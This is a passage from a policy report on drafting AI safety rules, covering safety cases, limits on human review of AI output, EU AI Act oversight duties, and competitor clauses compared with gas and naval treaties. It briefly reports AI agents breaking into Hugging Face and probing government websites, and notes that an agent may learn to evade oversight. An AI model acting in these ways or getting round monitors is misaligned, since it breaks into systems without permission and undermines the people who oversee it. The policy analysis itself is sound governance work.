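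Outside judges will still disagree if the rule doesn't specify what they should look for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examined 112 studies and found that AI safety cases often don't specify what level of risk is acceptable. It recommends that every case state its thresholds, the quality of evidence it relies on, and the changes that would require a fresh assessment. A law could specify these points and leave the argument to the developer. Feakins and colleagues would object if legislators also turned particular arguments into fixed standards, because that would remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful.

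The rule should also settle what happens when reviewers cannot agree. If the model moves to the next stage by default, a developer benefits from making its case hard to judge. If the model stays at its current stage, such as internal use, the developer has a reason to write clearly and can still meet the duty. How much waiting hurts the developer depends on how long the reviewers take and whether competitors have to wait too.

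## Keeping human review within human capacity

DeepMind's outside reviewers had three months to examine one safety case. Other rules require people to check what an AI system produces, approve its actions in advance, or be able to stop it. This work grows with the system's output, but each reviewer's hours are limited, so these duties easily become impractical. If unreviewed work piles up, the company has a reason to abandon the duty. If reviewers hurry to keep up, the company still complies on paper, but the check becomes a formality.

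### When the queue stops clearing

Suppose a company requires a person to review every change an AI system makes to the company's software. It has 20 reviewers who each spend two hours a day on this, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Together, the reviewers can review 160 changes a day (20 × 120 ÷ 15).

The AI system starts by making 100 changes a day, and its output grows by 10% a month, roughly tripling in a year. After *n* months it makes 100 × 1.1^*n* changes a day. Reviewers can no longer clear the queue in month 5, when the system makes 161 changes a day. The table assumes 20 working days a month.

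| Month | Changes a day | Backlog at the end of the month | Working days needed to clear it | Minutes per change if reviewers let no backlog form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None | 0 | 24 |
| 5 | 161 | 21 | Less than 1 | 14.9 |
| 8 | 214 | About 2,150 | 13 | 11.2 |
| 12 | 314 | About 11,200 | 70 | 7.6 |

In month 5, the backlog is only 21 changes, and a manager would expect the team to catch up. By month 12, a new change waits about three and a half months for review, unless reviewers have halved the time they spend on each one.

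Doubling the number of reviewers only delays the point at which the queue stops clearing to month 13. The growth rate matters more than the starting position. The queue stops clearing in month 10 if output grows by 5% a month, and in month 3 if it grows by 20%. Anyone drafting such a duty needs to know how fast the output is growing as well as how large it is now.

### A company that doubled its output

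In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 proposed changes to 44.3. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, but they are less sure of the size than of the direction because developers chose when to start using AI.

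Total volume grew 3.1-fold, about as fast as in the worked example, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

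The company kept up with the rising volume of changes by sending fewer of them through careful review. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Among changes that did receive comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before volume rose, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it raises the possibility that much of the lost review did little good. But the reversal rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reversing the change. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Safety rules are mostly meant to stop the rare change that does serious damage, and one such change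 would hardly affect the reversal rate.

This evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where output grew and human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code.

### Review inside the AI companies

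According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Infobae's report on a securities filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), puts the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level, though the two documents may count code differently. The increase in volume matters more for review than Claude's share, because reviewers would have no more to read if Claude wrote 90% of an unchanged amount of code.

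Anthropic warned that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't keep pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that this had already happened. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed code change, and calculated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs had got past the company's earlier checks, so this is good evidence for adding an automated reviewer, but it doesn't show what would happen if people stopped reviewing changes.

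Human involvement appears higher at Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. But a person can steer a change without reading it, so this figure doesn't show how much of the code people reviewed. Anthropic's figures have a similar limitation. Anthropic estimates that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do this without understanding the result. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

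According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags some 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and about 50 of them go to a person.

Human review of a billion decisions, at ten seconds each, would take 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for more than 17,000 people. Reading only the flagged transcripts, at half an hour each, would occupy 1,250 people full time. A law requiring human approval of every action would be impractical at Anthropic unless its agents did far less. A law requiring people to read every flagged transcript might be feasible, but the company could comply by flagging fewer transcripts.

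### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

More reviewers would help only if they noticed errors. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people use a flight simulator in which an automatic system checked for faults. People who were also steering and managing fuel often missed the faults that the system failed to catch, particularly when its reliability had been constant. People whose only task was monitoring did well. The problem therefore came from combining dependable automation with other work, and engineers in 2026 typically work under both conditions.

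People can also defer to AI when they aren't busy. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. People also find errors harder to spot when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for weapons and tools in artificial luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of these items when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did.

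None of these experiments tested professional engineers reading AI-written code at current volumes, so the percentages don't apply directly to them. But these engineers work under the same conditions, with a heavy load, a mostly reliable system and rare errors. Improving a model makes it more reliable and its errors rarer, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and stopped paying close attention over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97%. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. How often users approve dangerous requests would be a better test. Anthropic says that automatic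 checks matched or beat manual approval on every measure it tested, but it was testing its own product and wanted users to switch.

Using AI may also make people worse reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learning a new programming library with AI's help became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. They also cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision. A drafter can apply this finding by naming the person accountable for an approval, provided that person has time to do the review.

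### What Article 14 asks, and of whom

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and put them on the market, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override or ignore its output, and stop it safely.

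Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that buys software to sort job applications must therefore find someone to oversee it, while the supplier must make that oversight possible. Companies do not have to comply before December 2027.

Neither article generally requires a person to check every output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. This makes the duty much easier to meet as volume grows, but it also makes it harder to judge whether the duty has been met. One recruiter responsible for 50,000 applications may have a working stop button and all the required training but still be unable to notice a pattern of unfair rejections. The Act sets no maximum number of decisions per overseer, and Bodkin and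 colleagues note that it does not clearly define how much an overseer must understand.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must each verify it, with exceptions for some police and border work. With two checks per match and five minutes per check, 1,000 matches a day require 2,000 checks, or about 167 hours of work. If the system produces ten times as many matches, the deployer needs ten times as many hours or has to leave most matches unused. Leaving a match unused is lawful and usually safe, so the rule stays feasible.

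Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect people. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A company therefore can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies.

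Article 14 is harder to apply to AI agents because they take many steps between human decisions. Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for the article must address this gap, and warn that an agent trained by trial and error may learn to evade oversight. The Act excludes military systems and does not generally treat an AI developer's own coding tools as high-risk, so the fastest-growing review queues are mostly outside Article 14.

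### Weapons that must fire before a person can decide

A company that reviews too slowly loses business, but on a warship, waiting for a person to review a decision can kill the crew. Suppose a missile flies five metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres up. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. It then arrives in about 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, or about 30 seconds at 900 metres a second. A last-resort gun such as the American Phalanx can hit targets only within a mile or so, a distance the slower missile crosses in about five seconds.

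Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships, can find, track and fire at a missile without further human approval once the crew has switched it to automatic. A rule that a person must approve each shot would endanger the ship, because an attacker could defeat it with missiles too fast or too numerous for a person to approve every shot in time.

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, an automated anti-missile gun, was in standby mode. The attack shows that a defence that waits for people can respond too late, but the navy's investigation found that the crew had kept a poor watch, so a more alert crew might have protected the ship without giving up control.

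Human approval doesn't guarantee a sound decision. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew approved the shot, which killed both airmen. An American review later found that the army had trained its Patriot crews to trust the software. The crew was formally in control but had little time and almost no independent information.

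### "Meaningful" control or "appropriate" judgment

The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Supporters of the phrase generally mean that people need enough information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, and enough time to intervene. The United States prefers the wording of its own defence department directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

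The crew can comply if "meaningful" means deciding when to turn on the defence, where it may fire and at what, but if it means approving each shot, the ship can't comply and survive. The American wording remains feasible under either reading because the amount of judgment that is appropriate shrinks with the time available, which also makes it hard to name a weapon that would breach it. The directive is firmer in requiring senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or use them. Defences that protect crewed ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review if a person supervises them.

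Scharre and Lamberth warn that ambiguous limits can gradually give way to widespread use, and both phrases are ambiguous. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested more concrete limits on an autonomous weapon's targets and on the area, duration and scale of its use. A commander can set all of these before an attack, when there is time to think. Those limits suit a ship firing at missiles over open sea much better than a drone choosing human targets in a city, where the situation may change after the commander has decided.

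*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments at a conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the conference left open whether that text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

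### Five ways to use limited attention

A drafter who can't have everything reviewed still has several options, and each gives up something different.

| What people must do | Human time as output grows | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Grows at the same rate | Speed, or care once reviewers start to hurry |
| Review a random sample | Stays roughly constant | Most individual errors |
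| Review by level of risk | Grows more slowly | Errors that look low-risk |
| Approve plans instead of actions | Grows with the number of plans | Control over how the system carries out each plan |
| Watch and be able to halt | Depends on how much they must watch | Prevention of fast or irreversible harm |

Random sampling is good at catching widespread failures. If a fraction *p* of all work is faulty, the chance of finding at least one fault in *n* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 checks give a 99% chance when a quarter of the work is faulty, and 90 checks when 5% is. These numbers hardly depend on the total volume, so the duty stays feasible however much the AI produces. But a random sample is very unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage. In month 12 of the worked example, the AI makes nearly 6,300 changes, so a sample of 90 has about a 1.4%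 chance of including any particular one.

Bodkin and colleagues would use the sample to test people's understanding rather than check the code. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until somebody could. Staff wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully do. The audits would expose approvals given without understanding, and companies would face delays because of them. No company is known to have tried this, and it requires auditors as expert as the people they question.

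Reviewing by risk focuses effort on changes where an error would do the most harm, such as those to security or monitoring. Suppose 5% of the changes in the worked example are high-risk and each needs an hour of review. In month 12, they take about 16 of the 40 hours that reviewers have each day. At the same growth rate, reviewers start falling behind in month 22, and the company will then be tempted to reclassify some of the high-risk work as low-risk. A rule can make this harder by listing the high-risk categories and requiring reviewers to check a sample of the other changes to see whether they were classified correctly.

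When an agent takes hundreds of small steps, a person can review its plan instead of each step. For example, a reviewer could authorise an agent to replace a database over the weekend, using certain files and without touching customer records. The agent would have to stop and ask before departing from the plan. This lets the reviewer make one careful decision, but they may not foresee a harmful step that the plan allows.

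Halting a system takes little time, but someone has to know when to do it. In OpenAI's September incident, the work continued for two and a half hours after a person had started checking. Halting a system also can't recall a missile or a stolen copy of a model's weights. The power to halt is a useful last resort for every system, but a poor main safeguard for one that can do irreversible harm in seconds.

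Whichever option the drafter chooses, the rule can limit each reviewer's workload. American law has done this for cervical smear tests since a scandal in the 1980s, when overworked laboratory staff missed cancers. A technician may examine no more than 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, and the laboratory must recheck at least 10% of the cases each technician finds negative. An AI rule could set a minimum time per review or a maximum number of reviews per day, and regulators could change the figure if better tools made reviewing faster.

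The rule needs a default for work that nobody has reviewed, just as it does for a disputed safety case. If unreviewed work goes ahead automatically after a few days, the company saves money by employing too few reviewers. If the work has to wait, the company must hire more reviewers or slow its AI to a pace they can match.

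## Providing for rivals who do not obey

A company that slows its AI to a pace its reviewers can match may lose business to one that doesn't. Drafters can allow for this by making a duty conditional, so that it loosens when a rival ignores it. A conditional duty protects developers that are willing to obey, but it gives unwilling ones an excuse not to. Whether the protection is worth giving them that excuse depends on how much a developer loses by holding back alone.

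### When restraint endangers the restrained

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited a collective action problem among AI developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

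Suppose two equally matched developers, A and B, are competing for a market worth 12 points. If they behave alike, each gets 6. If one races while the other takes time for safety, the racer gets 10 and the other gets 2. A developer that races also loses an expected 2 points to accidents. The table gives A's result first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

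A does better by racing, whatever B does, since it gets 8 points instead of 6 if B restrains itself and 4 instead of 2 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 4. If both obeyed a rule requiring restraint, each would get 6, but if only A obeyed it, A would get 2.

The best choice changes with the circumstances. The next table shows only A's points.

| Situation | Both restrain | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
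|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal developers | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | Race |
| A is far ahead | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | Restrain |
| An accident harms both | 6 | 5 | −3 | −1 | Do whatever B does |

If A is far ahead, it gets 10 of the 12 points when both race or both show restraint, and a developer that races alone takes only 1 point from the other. That is less than the 2 points lost to accidents, so both should show restraint. This holds only while B is too far behind to catch up. In this example, a developer with a large lead loses less by slowing down, whereas in Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, President Trump gives America's large lead over China as a reason not to slow down.

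In the last row, an accident at either company hurts both, for example by turning customers against AI. The expected loss to each is 5 points if one company races and 7 if both do. A should now restrain if it trusts B to restrain, but should race if it doesn't. Sharing the loss changes A's best choice only if the loss is large enough. If each company that raced added only 2 points to both companies' expected losses, racing would still be the better choice for each.

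How quickly A detects a violation also matters. Suppose the points in the first table are monthly and the rule lasts a year. B breaks the rule from the first day, and A obeys until it notices the violation, then races for the rest of the year.

| Months before A responds | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 46 |
| 3 | 60 | 42 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 |
| 9 | 84 | 30 |

Each would have earned 72 points if both had obeyed all year, and 48 if both had raced all year. B therefore gains by cheating only if A takes more than six months to respond. If A responds after one month, it scores only 2 points less than if it had never trusted B. A disadvantage of sunset clauses is that B can gain by cheating in the last month before the rule expires, when A has no time to respond.

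### Gas: a duty that ended with the enemy's breach

When France and Britain ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, they added reservations under which it would "cease to be binding" on them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. Many other countries made similar reservations. These turned the ban on using gas into a promise not to use it first, which countries with their own gas could keep without leaving themselves defenceless.

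Britain and France never acted on the reservations in the Second World War. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, but President Roosevelt announced the same policy in 1943. Churchill went further in 1942 by threatening to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union.

The reservations did not say how a country should establish that its enemy had used gas. On 2 December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen and killed more than 80. Doctors at the port did not know what they were treating, and one possibility was that the Germans had dropped it. The Allies investigated before acting, and an American medical officer, Stewart Alexander, traced the gas to their own cargo after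 a diver found pieces of an American bomb in the harbour.

A right to retaliate doesn't help a country that has no means of retaliating. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Protocol when Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, but Ethiopia had no gas of its own. Italy argued that it was responding to Ethiopian atrocities. The French and British reservations would not have allowed the use of gas on those grounds, because they applied only if the enemy broke the gas ban itself.

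The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids chemical weapons even in retaliation. It replaced the threat of retaliation with inspections and a promise of help for any party that suffers a chemical attack. Britain and France have since withdrawn their reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had preserved their right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

### Naval limits that rose with a rival's fleet

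The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21 therefore contained an escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits if it thought its security was "materially affected by new construction" by a country not bound by them. The party had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then make "a proportionate increase" in the same type of ship.

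The clause could spread an arms race to countries that had no part in starting it. If Britain built more destroyers because of France, Japan could build more too, even though France was no greater threat to Japan than before. Britain used the clause only in 1936, to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The limits expired at the end of that year, so that use did little to test the clause.

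Britain, France and the United States signed another treaty in 1936, after Japan had left the conference. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States fitted 16-inch guns to its two *North Carolina*-class battleships, whose armour was designed to withstand only 14-inch shells. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its new ships because a redesign would have delayed them by 18 months. The clause allowed both navies to respond, but neither could make full use of it in time.

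A separate clause let parties exceed the tonnage limit if a country outside the treaty did so and their security required it. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say. They raised their own limit to 45,000 tons that June. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

The three governments had guessed correctly that Japan was exceeding the limit but had greatly underestimated by how much. The clause did not restrain Japan, but it let the others respond without abandoning the treaty. Britain planned its next battleships at about 40,000 tons, well below the new limit, so the higher limit did not force everyone to build up to it. The arrangement lasted until war broke out in September 1939.

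### The competitor clauses in AI frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two of these commitments can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the policy's threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It no longer has to wait once it believes it has lost its significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it must delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily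 delay for this.

These promises fit the payoff example quite well. A developer with a large lead can hold back, and one that fears a shared accident should hold back if its rivals do. But neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are less careful than others. Although Anthropic said in November that it had met the automated research threshold, there is no sign that it considers either promise to be in effect. With American developers only a few months apart, it would struggle to show that it was far ahead.

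OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, applies safeguards by default but lets OpenAI lower them if another developer develops or releases a model with high-risk or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show this. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism when it appeared.

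OpenAI's older clause is stricter than Anthropic's current one when nobody knows what competitors are doing. In that case, OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's appendix does not require it to delay.

OpenAI's clause probably survived until at least September, but an outsider can't safely assume that it still applies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, describes the *Preparedness Framework* as continuing alongside it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its rules. But the company still applied the old framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. Eight days later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to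 act*, cited the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow or stop unsafe work. The rules that OpenAI published on 18 November are organised around research, internal use and public release, with no heading for competitors.

### How these clauses go wrong

The party that wants to relax its duty usually decides whether the condition for relaxing it has been met. The 1930 naval treaty expressly relied on each party's own opinion, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has confirmed a competitor's conduct. Even a sincere company may give too much weight to evidence that would let it go faster.

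Mistakes can also compound, as they did in 1940 when stray bombs on London helped start the exchange of city bombing. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards worth 100 on some scale, and each underestimates the other's by 10. Under OpenAI's rule, A believes B is at 90 and can lower its own safeguards to 91. B then believes A is at 81 and lowers its safeguards to 82, after which A can go down to 73, even though both companies have tried to stay more careful than their rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not stop this, since each step can look harmless on its own.

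Finally, every developer can cite the risk from the others as a reason to continue. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance is still about 7.8%, so each of the five can truthfully say that stopping alone would not help much. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the total, and to report what it has done to encourage regulation. These duties make the argument more honest, but all five developers could still use it.

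Lowering safeguards also makes little sense as a response to a careless competitor. A country that kept poison gas for retaliation gave its enemy a reason not to attack, and a bigger battleship could offset an enemy's. But a developer that weakens its filters against biological weapons deters no one and puts a second dangerous model on the market. A competitor clause should therefore relax duties that make a developer fall behind, such as a waiting period before release, and keep the safeguards that protect other people.

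### Wording that limits the damage

| Clause | Evidence required | Notice | Proportion | Return to the old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas reservations | Not specified | None | None | None |
| Naval treaty of 1930 | A party's own opinion about building by outsiders | To the other parties, with reasons | Others may increase in proportion | None |
| Naval treaty of 1936, tonnage | An oversized ship built or ordered by an outsider | To the other parties | Only as far as security requires | None |
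| OpenAI, 2025 | Rigorous confirmation, by OpenAI | Public | Safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Clear or strong evidence, judged by Anthropic | None specified in the appendix | Match or exceed careful rivals | None |

None of these clauses requires a party to restore its original standard when the rival's conduct improves. The omission mattered little for battleships, because navies would not shrink ships they had already built, but a software company can put a safeguard back within weeks. Without a duty to do so, a brief lapse by one company can permanently lower the standard for all of them.

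A clause for an AI law might read as follows:

*A developer may shorten the waiting period before release if an independent assessor confirms that a competitor has released a comparable model without observing it. The developer must publish its reasons 14 days in advance. It may not shorten the period by more than half, and must restore the full period within 60 days of the assessor confirming that the competitor complies.*

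The limit of one half stops a spiral even if the assessor makes mistakes. The notice gives the competitor a chance to correct an error. In the payoff example, waiting an extra two weeks to respond would lower A's payoff by about 1 point, a small loss for avoiding a false alarm. For a faster threat, such as a rival about to take a decisive lead, the drafter could allow an immediate change that lapses unless the assessor confirms it within a month.

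### What restraint cost OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI said that making its research systems more secure had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. As a share of all the company's computing, the monitoring uses less than that, because it does not cover everything.

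Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, had just said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. But Anthropic also stopped some training for several weeks that summer, so OpenAI was not entirely alone in holding back.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon places the decision on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

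On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for an upgrade.

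OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) that the shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile. There was little sign of commercial damage at first. In September, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power may even lose less money than usual from a training pause, if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

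These cases show that a leading developer can pause for about two weeks or cancel a release without an obvious collapse in its business. They are much weaker evidence about a six-month pause, or about a smaller company with less money. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since another break-in could have harmed it. Its situation resembles the row of the payoff table in which accidents hurt everyone, not the harder case in which a developer holds back mainly to benefit others.

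OpenAI does not think restraint by one company is enough. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, whereas shared rules would let each developer know what its competitors must do. But the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and how a developer would show it was ready to pass that limit.

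### Who would notice a breach

A conditional duty depends on somebody finding out what rivals are doing. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements into four groups:

- agreements that let an independent body check compliance
- agreements under which states report on themselves
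- agreements that only provide for consultation
- agreements with no oversight at all

The largest group of agreements, nearly 40%, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Wan and colleagues' analysis, produced at a two-day research event, counts agreements but doesn't measure how well states obeyed them. Oversight isn't always necessary. The 1925 gas ban had no inspectors, yet states mostly obeyed it, partly because soldiers would notice a gas attack. The 1936 naval treaty had more trouble because Japan could hide the size of a ship behind screens. AI training is even easier to hide because it happens inside ordinary data centres.

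The AI clauses require different amounts of information about competitors. OpenAI's clause is fairly easy to check when it concerns a released model, because outsiders can test the model and often find out whether its filters work. It is much harder to check when a competitor uses the model only internally. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them. If there are five, and Anthropic is 90% sure that each is careful, it can be only about 59% sure that all five are (0.9^5), assuming its possible mistakes are unrelated. Poor information therefore makes this promise less likely to take effect.

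Independent assessors inside the companies could provide some of that evidence. Those now working at OpenAI have a secure workspace on its premises and can talk to employees. But OpenAI cannot learn how careful its rivals are from assessments of OpenAI alone. Each major developer would need comparable assessors who were free to tell the other developers whether it was complying, even if they kept the technical details secret.

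The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, provides only a little of this. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. On Wan and colleagues' scale, these promises are closer to consultation and self-reporting than to independent checks. Shared alerts could help a developer learn that a competitor has had an accident, but not that it has quietly dropped a safeguard. Without common limits, the signers would also have no agreed way to decide whether a developer had taken too much risk.

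The signers of the Paris Call include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. Wan and colleagues recommend starting with willing countries, as the treaty on cluster munitions did when 111 states signed it without the United States, Russia or China. That approach works better for duties that signers can safely perform whatever others do. A developer deciding whether it can wait needs information about the rivals most likely to overtake it, and Anthropic would learn nothing about Google through the Paris Call.

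## Testing the draft and keeping it current

A drafter can find many of these weaknesses before anyone has to obey the rule, by writing down the technical assumptions it relies on and looking for whatever would overturn them. The navies that signed the submarine rules and the company that promised to pause both relied on such assumptions.

### Three questions for a draft

The drafter tests the text by asking, for each phrase, what assumption about the technology it depends on, what would show that assumption to be false, and how soon that could happen. Finally, the drafter asks who would gain if a party that obeys were left exposed, in order to find duties that endanger those who follow them. The best people to answer these questions are those with a reason to find faults, such as engineers at the companies the rule would bind or a team paid to evade it.

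*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that some of the answers should stay in the finished text. The idea comes from aviation, where the DO-330 standard lists the changes after which engineers must requalify a software tool. An AI rule would similarly name the events that end its validity, a date for rechecking it even if none of them happens, and the person who must start the recheck. According to the paper, no current AI governance instrument does this, so people treat each one as permanently valid by default.

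### One clause, tested

The following clause is invented:

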